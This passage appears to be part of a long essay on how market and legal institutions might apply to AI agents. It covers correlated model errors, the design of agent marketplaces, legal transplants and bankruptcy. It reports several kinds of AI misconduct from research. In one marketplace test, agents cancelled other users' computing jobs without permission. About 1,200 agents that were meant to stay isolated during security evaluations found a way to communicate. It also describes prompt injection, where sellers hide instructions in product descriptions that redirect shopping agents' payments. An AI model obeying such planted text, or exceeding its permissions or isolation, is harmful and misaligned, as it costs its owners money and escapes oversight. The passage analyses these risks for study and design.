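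Suppose that many agents estimate what a lamp is worth, and that each is typically wrong by $10. The variance of their average error is

*s*² × (*c* + (1 − *c*)/*n*)

where *s*² is the variance of one agent's error, *n* the number of agents and *c* the correlation between any two agents' errors. If *c* is 0, the errors are unrelated, and if it is 1, the agents all make the same error. Adding agents shrinks the second term but not the first. The table shows the typical error of the average, which is the square root of the variance:

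| Agents | *c* = 0 | *c* = 0.3 | *c* = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| 10 | $3.16 | $6.08 | $8.91 |
| 1,000 | $0.32 | $5.48 | $8.78 |

With *c* at 0.3, the variance for a thousand agents is about 0.30*s*², compared with 0.001*s*² for independent ones. That is about the same variance as for three independent agents, and using a million agents would hardly reduce it further.

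In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions. The models came from three different companies, yet their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. All three models also overestimated how often the answer would be yes, and averaging their forecasts cannot remove a shared bias. However, the measure itself produces some of the correlation. Two independent forecasters who know nothing about the questions and always answer 50% would make identical errors on every one.

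*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a multiple-choice test with three wrong answers per question. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A buyer who chooses the best model from each of several companies may therefore get models that make many of the same mistakes.

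*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) analysed similar data but allowed for the difficulty of each question, since two students who both fail the hardest question in an exam have not necessarily copied from each other. Much of the apparent correlation disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative. But researchers infer difficulty from how many models fail, so a question looks hard if every model makes the same mistake on it. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, they found almost no excess correlation, but it reappeared as they added other companies' models.

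An insurer can largely ignore this dispute, because if all its customers' agents fail at once, the claims arrive together whether or not hard cases are the cause. The cause matters more to a customer deciding whether to switch models, because switching helps only if the old model had a weakness that the new one lacks.

### Insurance, second opinions and rival suppliers

An insurer's worst case is one flaw that causes every customer's loss, but partly correlated losses are costly too. If 1,000 insured agents each have a 1% chance a year of causing a $100,000 loss, the expected claim is $1,000 per policy. If the losses are independent, the average claim typically differs from that by about $315. If the correlation *c* is 0.3, the typical difference is about $5,460, and selling more policies would barely reduce it.

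A second opinion also loses much of its value when both agents tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose an agent checking a contract misses 10% of serious faults. If a second agent also misses 10%, but independently, only 1% of faults get past both. That rises to 3.7% if their misses have a correlation of 0.3. If the correlation is 0.77, it rises to almost 8%, and the second agent catches only about a fifth of the faults the first missed. Kim and colleagues found this effect when they used one model to mark another's answers. The marker tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too.

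Competition between suppliers protects customers partly because someone rejected by one firm can try another. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Random ranking is an extreme comparison, since 20 competent human recruiters would also agree about many weak candidates. Kim and colleagues also cite research suggesting that shared judgement can even help applicants on average, because those with several offers can choose among them.

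Firms have little reason to choose different models on their own. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a 2021 result by computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, who showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off. A competition authority that counts firms would find 20 employers here, even if they all relied on one model.

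Identical agents can also interfere with one another without making any factual mistake. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports an experiment in which nine agents had to choose between two services, A and B, without seeing one another's choices. The services could complete eight of the nine jobs if the agents divided themselves correctly. The agents had the same prompt, and some groups also learned that A had just completed a job. When all nine acted on this and chose A, B went unused. If each had chosen A with a probability of 81%, they would have completed 7.29 jobs on average. People often spread out because they have different habits or can see a queue, but identical agents may need a dispatcher or deliberate randomness to do so.

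### Instructions inside a message

An attacker can exploit shared weaknesses. An agent built on a language model receives its owner's instructions, a seller's messages and the web pages it opens as one long text. Developers label the parts and train the model to give the owner's instructions priority. But because this priority is learned, it can fail when the wording is unfamiliar. A seller may therefore be able to hide an instruction in a product description and have the agent carry it out as if it came from the owner. Engineers call this prompt injection. A supplier's letter can fool a human clerk, but the clerk rarely mistakes it for an order from the boss.

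In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested such attacks in a market that Microsoft built for experiments. AI agents acting for customers searched for restaurants or building contractors, questioned the businesses' agents and paid for an order. Some businesses added manipulative text to their descriptions, from invented awards and customer reviews to hidden instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of it. Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, but was somewhat vulnerable to the more forceful hidden instructions. Hidden instructions often led GPT-4o and two smaller open models to send every payment to the dishonest business.

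These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. But Bansal and colleagues used a fixed set of attacks, and a real attacker could keep changing the text until it worked.

The closest legal remedies are the rules on fraud and undue influence. Fraud requires a false statement, such as a claim to an award the seller never won. Under the English Fraud Act, such a claim can count even if only a machine reads it. But an instruction to choose a certain seller is neither true nor false. A court could treat it as a false claim to speak for the agent's owner if it imitates the owner's instructions. That argument is weaker if the text merely tells the agent what to do.

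A court can set aside a bargain for undue influence, even if nobody lied, when one person abused another's trust or dependence. For example, a carer might pressure an elderly patient into signing over a house. The doctrine usually depends on the relationship between the two people. A shopping agent has no such relationship with a seller it has just encountered, and is vulnerable instead because of how it processes text.

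Even if the law clearly covered hidden instructions, their scale would make it hard to enforce. A human swindler has to persuade each victim separately, but text that works on one copy of a model will probably work on many others. A seller who tricked 100,000 agents into overpaying by $5 each would collect $500,000. Each owner would have lost too little to justify suing, and many would never notice. Systems such as CaMeL address the cause by stopping untrusted text from redirecting an agent.

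### Buyers that take the first offer

Sellers can also exploit agents' predictable behaviour without deceiving them. Bansal and colleagues found that every model they tested strongly favoured the first offer. Agents accepted the first offer 60–100% of the time and the third almost never, which Bansal and colleagues describe as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the fastest business. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always took the first offer. GPT-4.1 was the least biased when hiring contractors, choosing the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

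These percentages do not measure how much the habit costs customers. Taking the first of several equally good offers saves time and loses nothing, but the customer loses out if a better offer comes later. If an agent accepts a $22 meal from the first restaurant to answer, and another restaurant offers the same meal for $18 a few seconds later, the customer pays $4 more than necessary. The second restaurant also learns that it would win more business with a faster computer than with a lower price.

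A related experiment suggests that the harm can be substantial. When Bansal and colleagues increased the number of search results from three to 100, the benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4, even though more choice should help a careful buyer. (GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may have hurt its result.) Most agents contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Bansal and colleagues suspect that longer lists led to early offers from unsuitable businesses, which the agents accepted.

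Contract law offers no remedy, because a seller who answers quickly has done nothing wrong. Public bodies deal with a similar problem by setting a closing date for bids and opening them together. A marketplace could do the same by holding offers for a few seconds and delivering them as a batch, as in the batch auctions proposed for share trading. It should also shuffle the offers, because a model may favor one position in a list. Most of the stronger models showed no such preference in search results, but the small model Qwen3-4B chose the third of three identical businesses 57.1% of the time for restaurants and 66.7% for contractors.

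### Machines that make more machines

Copying creates a different danger if agents help decide how many copies exist. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which machines produce both goods for people and new machines. People decide how much electricity each machine gets, and its software determines how the machine divides its output between goods and new machines. Every new machine carries a copy of that software.

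Suppose a machine lasts for one period and produces three units of output. With the best software, it makes one replacement machine and two units of goods. A copying error then creates software that makes an average of 1.01 machines and 1.99 units of goods. Owners would hardly notice the change, but this line of machines grows by 1% each generation. If it began as one machine in a million, it would match the ordinary machines in number after about 1,400 generations. Later errors could produce lines that grow faster.

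Prices can prevent this if buyers understand the software perfectly. Such buyers pay nothing for machines that copy themselves too much, so firms lose money by powering those machines and the line dies out. If buyers can see only an imprecise measure of how many copies a machine has made, they can't detect small deviations. Ely and Szentes prove that the only stable outcome is then an economy in which machines make only more machines and people consume nothing. In their model, this happens however precise the measure is, unless it is perfect.

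That conclusion depends on the shape of the measurement errors. Suppose errors range up to 0.1 in either direction, and owners scrap all the copies made by a machine whose reading is outside the normal range. Ely and Szentes assume that errors become vanishingly rare near the 0.1 limit. With a triangular distribution, which has this property, owners catch the 1.01 machine only 0.5% of the time, and its line still grows by about 0.5% a generation. If all errors up to 0.1 are equally likely, owners catch it 5% of the time and its line shrinks by about 4% a generation, so an imperfect measure can be enough to stop the line from growing.

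Other assumptions matter too. Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a comment on an earlier draft, suggests changes such as rising production costs, which would slow the copying, and better contracts between people and machines. The model also lets each machine install its own software on the next one. An owner could instead install every copy from a master version and compare cryptographic fingerprints, which would reveal an altered program even if nobody understood what the alteration did. This safeguard works less well for agents that keep learning, because their software is supposed to change.

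*The Selfish Machine*, by Boudry and Friederich, disputes a broader argument by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks that natural selection will give AI systems drives such as self-preservation and dominance. They argue that evolutionary processes can be more or less Darwinian. Ely and Szentes's model does not require such drives, only that machines differ in how often they copy themselves. But if people choose which versions to copy, the process is closer to breeding than to natural selection, and the model's result may not hold.

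Company law has long dealt with managers who spend profits on expansion when shareholders would prefer dividends. Shareholders can inspect accounts, vote and replace the manager. As a model for AI agents, this depends on owners being able to recognise excessive growth. Unlike an AI agent that can be copied, a human manager also cannot appoint a thousand successors with exactly the same inclinations.

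### Teams in which nobody takes charge

Well-behaved agents can still produce bad results as a group. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same tasks to a single agent and to a team of one project manager and eight programmers. In one task, the agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. It could not do both, because each treatment cost $4,000 and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings.

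With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model, the gap was about 1 point. In a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models tested, at 3 points. A model's record on its own, or even in one team, is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave in another team.

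Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer worked on one module, and teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole system, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, but explained the news results much less clearly. A language model assessed the behaviours from transcripts and had access to each run's outcome, which may have biased its assessments.

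People have the same failing. In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané showed that bystanders are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. A common human remedy is to make one person responsible. Srinivasan and colleagues tried this by having the manager appoint a safety lead with authority to change any part of the system, which usually improved results. The most reliable arrangement combined the lead with a written safety specification, while group chats and mutual reviews were unreliable. All the models came from Anthropic, so the remedy may work differently with other companies' models.

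A manager can appoint a lead because the whole team works for one owner. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that served different people but shared a resource. In one setting, researchers' agents drew on a computing budget too small for everyone's jobs. With Claude Opus 5, a single agent serving all the researchers achieved 64% of the best possible result, while a team of separate agents that could message one another achieved 30%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32% and 12%. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Some models from other companies were less passive and often cancelled or cut back other people's jobs without permission.

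Claude teams with a lead used their computing budget better at every team size. With instructions to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight outperformed the single agent. But in a market, the owners would first have to agree on whose agent should lead and whose jobs matter most. A single agent acting for everyone has the same problem as a human broker with rival clients, since loyalty to one can mean disloyalty to another.

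Appointing a lead agent made almost no difference when agents ordered a meal or booked a trip together. One user had a particular request, such as eating early because of medication. The agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the request, but in a third to a half of cases it ordered before reading the message. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed attempts by Opus 5 without changes, the agents satisfied the request 45.5% of the time. This rose to 47.4% when only a lead could place the order, and to 73.1% when the ordering system blocked the purchase until the agent had read its messages. A marketplace could add that check without putting any owner's agent in charge.

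## What a human precedent can and cannot show

Researchers experimenting on AI agents found that blocking a purchase until the buyer had read their messages worked much better than the familiar human remedy of putting somebody in charge. Few human markets need such a rule. If remedies like this often outperform familiar human ones, the history of human institutions may be a poor guide to what will work among AI agents.

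### A large record with one kind of participant

Gurney and Morstatter make the general case against relying on that history. They call the human record "of size one in the capacities that matter for agents" because everyone in it had a private mind, learned skills instead of copying them, and remained a single person. This is true across the huge number of markets, courts and firms that people have run over thousands of years in very different societies.

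A simple equation makes the problem clearer. Suppose that how well a market works, *y*, depends on whether it has a certain rule (*R* is 1 or 0) and on whether operators can copy its traders (*C* is 1 or 0):

*y* = *a* + *bR* + *cC* + *dRC*

People can't be copied, so *C* is always 0 in human markets, and comparing markets with and without the rule measures only *b*, its effect when participants can't be copied. Among agents that operators can copy, the rule's effect is *b* + *d*, where *d* is the difference that copying makes. If *b* is 10 and *d* is −12, the rule helps people but has an effect of −2 on agents, which harms them. More human data would make the estimate of *b* more precise but would provide no estimate of *d*.

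Some of the ways AI agents differ from individual people already have precedents. Corporations can merge, divide and outlive their founders. Trading programs acted faster than people long before language models could buy things, so the flash crash is direct evidence about the effects of speed. Human precedent is least useful for copying, since no human trader could turn into a thousand identical traders in a second.

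Some of these capacities are also matters of choice, and Gurney and Morstatter give transparency and willingness to copy as examples. A marketplace could admit only agents whose operators had agreed not to copy them. If it could enforce that agreement, *C* would return to 0 and the human evidence would be relevant again. Even with copying, many resources would stay scarce. Two agents that share a skill still can't use the same processor at the same moment, so rationing rules still have a purpose even if they ration different things.

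Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, reaches a similar conclusion from political economy and the study of how groups acquire knowledge. He draws seven principles from research on human institutions, including reciprocity, independent judgement and a right to challenge decisions, but warns against assuming that they will work for agents. His main example is scientific publishing, where peer review has survived partly because papers take a long time to write.

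If each paper needs three reviews, a scientist who writes two papers a year can review six papers in return. An agent that writes two papers a day would have to review 2,190 a year. Törnberg suggests that operators should earn credits by reviewing and spend them when they submit, but acknowledges that this could encourage superficial reviews and collusion.

Törnberg proposes testing such rules on matched populations of agents, with the same models, tasks and resources but different institutions. This would directly measure *b* + *d* in the equation. Such a comparison is rarely possible among people, because societies with different rules also differ in wealth and history. Törnberg runs MoltJournal, a journal for research agents that applies several of the principles, and so has a stake in the programme. The article describes the journal's rules but does not report a comparison with other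 rules.

Results from such trials could go out of date quickly, because the experiments on sanctions had different outcomes for different models, and an operator can replace a model overnight. A trial is much cheaper with agents than with people, but someone may have to repeat it whenever a new model enters the market.

### Moving law between countries

Human history contains evidence about rules used outside the setting where they developed. Countries have copied one another's laws since antiquity, a practice lawyers call legal transplantation.

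In a 1973 lecture, the labour lawyer Otto Kahn-Freund asked how a legislator could tell which foreign rules would work at home. The published version, *On Uses and Misuses of Comparative Law* (Kahn-Freund, 1974), places legal rules on a scale from a carburettor, which a mechanic can move to another car of the same kind, to a kidney, which a body may reject after a transplant. Montesquieu had written in 1748 that one nation's laws could suit another only by great chance, because laws depended on climate, religion, customs and government. Kahn-Freund thought most of these obstacles had shrunk among industrial countries, while differences in political power had become more important.

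Divorce law illustrates the first change. It might seem very hard to transplant from one country to another, yet England borrowed both principles and details from Australia and New Zealand. Britain's Industrial Relations Act 1971 illustrates the second. It took many of its rules on unions from the United States, where a collective agreement was usually a formal document for one workplace that a judge could interpret. In Britain, an agreement was often just one stage in continuous bargaining, and much depended on unwritten custom.

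Britain's Industrial Relations Act 1971 based its system for registering unions partly on Australia's. The Australian system depended on compulsory arbitration, in which a union could take full part only if it registered. Britain had no compulsory arbitration, so registration offered a British union much less. Kahn-Freund predicted that the transplanted rules would become textbook examples of rejection. Most large unions refused to register, and Parliament repealed the Act in 1974.

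The legal historian Alan Watson was much more impressed by how often law moves successfully from one society to another. In *Legal Transplants* (1993, first published in 1974), he disputes the idea that a society's law usually grows out of that society. He calls such transplants overwhelmingly common and follows them from the ancient Near East to Scotland, Massachusetts and New Zealand.

A rule can spread for reasons that have little to do with its effects. Bakardjieva Engelbrekt, in *Legal and Economic Discourses on Legal Transplants*, quotes Watson's later explanation of why lawmakers borrow: "Borrowing is much easier than thinking." Schauer, in *The Politics and Incentives of Legal Transplantation*, suggests that governments also borrow for political advantage and reputation. An institution's popularity is therefore weak evidence that it works. The same caution applies when lawmakers propose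 registers and licences for AI agents because they already know how to write them.

A legal text copied from one country to another can also develop into different law. *Comparative Law as the Study of Transplants and Receptions* (Graziadei 2006) gives the example of an article in the French civil code on damage caused by things in someone's custody, which became the basis of a comprehensive system of strict liability in France. No such system developed in Italy or the Netherlands, which had adopted versions of the code. The comparative lawyer Pierre Legrand goes further and argues that legal transplants are impossible because only a meaningless form of words can cross a border, but this view makes it hard to explain why some transplants work much better than others.

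Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard (2001), in *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect*, classed 49 countries by how they had acquired their modern legal systems, mostly in the nineteenth century. Ten had developed their law internally, and 39 had received it from abroad. They counted a receiving country as "receptive" if it had adapted the law to local conditions or if its people already knew the basic principles. Japan qualified because it studied several foreign systems, moved from French drafts to a mainly German model and left room for local custom. Colombia, which had copied a Spanish commercial code almost blindly, was one of 28 "unreceptive" transplants.

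Berkowitz and colleagues then combined ratings of courts, the rule of law, corruption, and the risks of broken contracts and expropriation into an index of "legality" for 1980–95. They controlled for whether a country's law belonged to the English, French, German or Scandinavian family, and for membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Unreceptive transplantation was associated with legality 0.70 standard deviations lower, and belonging to the French family with legality 0.48 standard deviations lower. Countries with receptive transplants did about as well as those that had developed their own law.

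The study also estimates that a receptive transplant would have raised Colombia's income per person in 1994 from $1,400 to about $3,785. That figure is much less certain than the basic pattern. Only four of the 28 unreceptive transplants belonged to the OECD at the start of 1994, compared with 18 of the other 21 countries, so it is hard to separate the effect of transplantation from whatever else made countries rich. Australia counts as receptive because English settlers brought laws they knew, but they also brought capital and trading connections. The classification also does not account for how unfamiliar those laws were to Aboriginal people.

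Some of the classifications are debatable too. Berkowitz and colleagues reclassified several doubtful countries, and the main result held. With a different set of ratings from 1997–98, the gap grew to 87% of a standard deviation. Bakardjieva Engelbrekt criticises earlier economists for reducing legal systems to scores, but finds Berkowitz and colleagues' interpretation more convincing than theirs. The criticism still partly applies to the newer study, because its main index uses the earlier economists' ratings.

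Graziadei also has doubts about the economic indicators, but agrees that how a law is transferred seems to matter more than the nature of the law. Spamann's *Contemporary Legal Transplants* (2009) documents that legal families still influence how formal law spreads. This complicates any claim that the families no longer matter, but it concerns which laws countries copy, not how well the copies work.

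### From another country to another kind of trader

A commercial code can fail when Colombia borrows it from Spain, but several causes of failure between countries are absent when the code is applied to AI agents. Agents have no trade unions to boycott a register, and a language model has probably been trained on more commercial law than any nineteenth-century merchant had read. The interest groups that Kahn-Freund worried about still exist, though they now include developers, payment companies and marketplaces.

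Much of the law does not have to be transplanted. When Marta's agent sells route plans to a haulage firm, both sides have the same courts, lawyers and property law as before. A rule that makes Marta pay for her agent's broken promises still acts on a human, so it is fairly close to the carburettor end of Kahn-Freund's scale, where rules transfer easily. A rule that works only if the agent itself fears a penalty or values its reputation is much closer to the kidney end, where the transplant may be rejected.

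The history of legal transplants is useful mainly as a warning that an institution can depend on hidden conditions. An Australian official could have run the union register for years without asking why unions joined it. Japan's experience also suggests taking time to adapt an institution before adopting it. For a marketplace of AI agents, that might mean deciding whether a reputation record should attach to the owner or the model before the first agent starts trading.

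### New technology and old law

Lawyers had a similar argument when the internet was new. In 1996 the American judge Frank Easterbrook compared the law of cyberspace to "the law of the horse". A course on horse law could collect cases about horse sales, kicks, racing licences and careless vets, but students would learn more from general courses on property, contracts and accidents. On this view, a lawyer who wants to understand the sale of Celine's bicycle should start with the law of sales and treat the software as a detail.

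Lawrence Lessig replied in 1999 that cyberspace could teach lawyers the general lesson that law is only one of the things that regulate behaviour. The others are social norms, prices and what he called architecture, meaning the physical or technical design of a place. One of his examples was the sale of pornography to children. In a shop, a child cannot easily pass as an adult, so a ban is fairly easy to enforce. Online, the seller could not see the buyer, so the same ban worked much less well.

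The ban had always depended on the seller being able to see the buyer, although nobody needed to write that into a statute. Lessig's example therefore supports checking the conditions each rule needs in order to work. It does not require a separate body of law for everything that happens online, and it is compatible with Easterbrook's advice to begin with general principles.

In 2013 Neil Richards, a lawyer, and William Smart, a roboticist, warned of an "android fallacy", the mistake of thinking of a robot as a kind of person because it looks human or seems to act independently. They wanted the law to treat robots as tools and pay attention to what they can actually do. An AI agent's fluent English may lead people to make the same mistake in trade, for example when the agent apologises warmly for a late delivery.

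But calling something a tool can also mislead. Rebecca Crootof's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy* (2018) considers whether lawyers could treat autonomous weapons as ordinary weapons, soldiers, child soldiers or animals used in war. Comparing them to ordinary weapons understates how independently they can act, and the other comparisons overstate it. All four also suggest a single object or body, which may not describe a system spread over many machines. Crootof accepts that analogies help extend existing law to new cases, but concludes that autonomous weapons need additional rules.

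Possible comparisons for a trading agent include a tool, an employee, a Roman slave and a company, and a court need not use the same one for every purpose. DeMott's view of software as an instrumentality, or tool, may settle who is bound by a contract, while company law may be a better guide to keeping an agent's funds separate from its owner's.

### Institutions that may not depend on human nature

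One reply to the sample-of-one argument is that some institutions arise from scarcity and conflicting interests, which AI agents also face. In the model of the law merchant, for instance, whether the system works depends on gains, costs and the chance of another trade, but not on the traders' bodies or emotions. Any traders that fit the model should behave as it predicts, but it is difficult to establish that a particular agent fits.

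H. L. A. Hart used a related argument to explain why legal systems everywhere have some rules in common. He listed five plain facts about people that give them reason to restrain violence, protect property and keep promises. Hart also imagined people with shells like giant land crabs who could extract food from the air. They would have much less need for rules on violence or property. The last column of the table applies his list to AI agents:

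| Fact about people | What it helps to explain | Does it hold for AI agents? |
|---|---|---|
| They are easy to hurt | Bans on violence | Less clearly, since an operator may restore a deleted agent from a copy |
| They are roughly equal in power | Compromise under common rules | Often not, since a stronger model can keep getting better terms |
| They care about others only to a limited extent | Rules that are both necessary and possible | Usually, since agents serve owners with different interests |
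| Resources are limited | Property | Yes for money and computing power, less so for skills |
| Their understanding and self-control are limited | Penalties for those who break the rules | Partly, since agents make mistakes but may not respond to penalties |

On this list, property is more likely to work among AI agents than punishment is. A rule that relies on the two sides being roughly equal needs particular care, because the weaker side can lose even if everyone follows the rule.

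Gurney and Morstatter accept that a careful search for workable institutions might keep leading back to familiar ones, which they say would be the first evidence from such a search that human institutions have deeper causes than human limitations. However, the results would be hard to interpret if the search used language models. Törnberg recounts that in OpenAI's security evaluations in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation found a way to communicate, divided up tasks and developed shared conventions. This may have happened because cooperation tends to produce such arrangements, or because the models' training data described human teams.

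The simple pricing programs that learned to collude are better evidence on this point, because they had neither human nature nor training on human text. Rewards and repeated contact were enough for them to learn to punish price cuts.

Training on human text could still make human institutions work better among agents. Two models that have both learned what a lamp normally costs may agree that a price of 60 cents is a mistake. They would resemble what Berkowitz and colleagues describe as a population already familiar with the principles of the law it received. But knowing a rule is only one condition for an institution to work, since a model can explain what a fine is and still have nothing to lose from one.

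A more practical reply is that courts cannot wait for this debate to end. The tribunal that heard Jake Moffatt's claim had to decide whether he would get his money, and it applied the ordinary law of misrepresentation. Kolt similarly argues that AI agents in practice either comply with the law or violate it, whatever their legal status. Human law will therefore apply to much of what they do, but this does not guarantee that it will have its usual effects, which Colombia's commercial code lacked even though it was law.

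### When a new capacity changes an institution

A change in the participants can remove the need for an institution, and money is an example. In *Money Is Memory* (1998), the economist Narayana Kocherlakota proved that, in several standard models of trade, people could achieve whatever they can with money if they instead had a complete shared memory of past dealings. Gurney and Morstatter cite the result as a formal precedent for their view that capacities determine which institutions are feasible.

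Suppose one agent cleans data, a second translates and a third draws maps. The cleaner needs a translation, the translator needs a map, and the mapmaker needs clean data. Each service costs $1 to provide and is worth $3 to the agent that receives it. No two of them can barter, because in each pair only one wants what the other provides. With money, each pays $2 for the service it needs and receives $2 for the one it provides, so each gains $2 overall.

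A shared ledger can produce the same result. Each agent starts with zero points, gains a point for providing a service and loses a point for receiving one. The agents serve anyone whose balance is not negative. The translator serves the cleaner, the mapmaker serves the translator, and the cleaner serves the mapmaker. All three end with zero points and a gain of $2. If the cleaner had refused to serve the mapmaker, its balance would have stayed at −1 and nobody would have served it again.

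People could not run a large economy this way because they cannot remember or check what millions of strangers have done. Software might be able to, but each trader would have to be reliably identified every time it trades. Otherwise, a cheat could keep returning under new names, each with a balance of zero, and collect a $3 service each time without providing anything. Money is safer in this respect because a trader who returns under a new name gets no new money to spend.

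A rule that newcomers must provide a service before they receive one could protect the ledger, with a fixed number of starting points to get trade going. But those points would then work as money. Better memory could make money unnecessary, but money could become useful again if agents can easily create new identities.

A new capacity can also change how a penalty affects people. Suppose a city charges a $100 fine for a minor offence and its inspectors catch one offence in fifty, so the average penalty is $2 per offence. If AI agents watched every camera and caught every offence, the average would rise to $100. A legislator who kept the old fine because it had worked for decades would therefore in effect be raising the penalty. Kolt warns that perfect enforcement could also prevent people from resisting or challenging unjust laws.

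### Testing a precedent on bankruptcy

These arguments suggest four steps for anyone who wants to use a human institution as a model:

1. Name the function that the institution should perform.
2. List the facts about the participants on which that function depends.
3. Check each fact separately for the agents and for their owners.
4. Run a trial in which the rule changes and everything else stays the same.

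Bankruptcy is a useful example because it has more than one function. The first is to stop creditors from racing to seize a debtor's assets. Suppose Marta's route-planning business is an A-corp that owes ten creditors $10,000 each. A buyer would pay $60,000 for the whole business, but its parts would fetch only $30,000 if creditors seized them separately. In a race, the three fastest creditors would be repaid in full and the other seven would get nothing. In bankruptcy, the creditors must stop collecting while an official sells the business and divides the money. Each would receive $6,000 before costs.

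The second function is to give people a fresh start. American law cancels many of the debts that remain after a personal bankruptcy, which lawyers call a discharge. Without it, someone with hopeless debts might have little reason to earn more, since creditors could take much of the extra income. The two functions depend on different facts:

| Function | Condition | Does it hold for AI agents? |
|---|---|---|
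| Stop the race | The debtor owns assets that creditors can share | Only if the law lets an agent or its company own them |
| Stop the race | The business is worth more whole | Sometimes, although copied software may lose little when creditors divide it |
| Stop the race | Creditors obey an order to stop | Only if programs that seize assets automatically can receive and obey the order |
| Stop the race | An official can recover payments made to favoured creditors | Often not, if settlement is final and the recipient has disappeared |
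| Fresh start | The debtor cannot simply begin again as someone else | No, unless agents have a lasting identity |
| Fresh start | Relief gives the debtor a reason to work | Doubtful, since an agent works when its operator runs it |

The first function is worth keeping for an A-corp, but the procedure would have to be much faster. An American bankruptcy official can often recover payments that a failing business made to favoured creditors during the previous 90 days. An agent that makes ten payments a second would make almost 78 million in that time. It might also run out of money long before anyone asked a court to intervene.

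The case for giving agents a discharge is much weaker. American law normally makes a person wait eight years between discharges in liquidation cases. Suppose agents could also have their debts discharged under this rule, and an operator started a hundred copies of one agent. If each copy borrowed $1,000, spent it on computing power for the operator and went bankrupt, the operator would gain $100,000 worth of computing power. The eight-year rule would not stop the operator from doing the same with another hundred copies. Lenders would soon refuse to deal with agents unless an owner guaranteed the debt.

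Owners may still need a discharge themselves. If a court ordered Priya to repay the $400,000 that her agent borrowed, she would have the same reason for a fresh start as any other failed shopkeeper. But American law does not cancel a debt obtained by fraud. In *Bartenwerfer v. Buckley* (2023), the US Supreme Court applied that exception to a woman who had not known about her husband's fraud in selling a house as her business partner. If Priya's agent had invented sales figures to get the loan, the lender would argue that the exception covered her too. Priya could answer with DeMott's view that the software was nobody's legal agent, and the court would have to decide whether anyone had committed fraud.

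A marketplace's designers could test the first function by running matched markets in which agents lend to one another. In some, creditors would collect as fast as they could. In others, the system would freeze a borrower's account once its debts exceeded its assets, then divide what was left among the creditors. The designers should instruct some borrowers to pay copies of themselves just before failing, and should vary the delay before the freeze from a second to an hour.

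The comparison would include how much creditors recovered, how much they were willing to lend, and how many solvent businesses the system froze by mistake. In Marta's case, an orderly sale could increase what creditors received by up to $30,000. Even if bankruptcy works well for people, the designers should abandon the rule if the freeze usually came after the money was gone, or if it blocked so many honest traders that lending nearly stopped. They would also need a court's view on whether the freeze binds creditors who never joined the marketplace.
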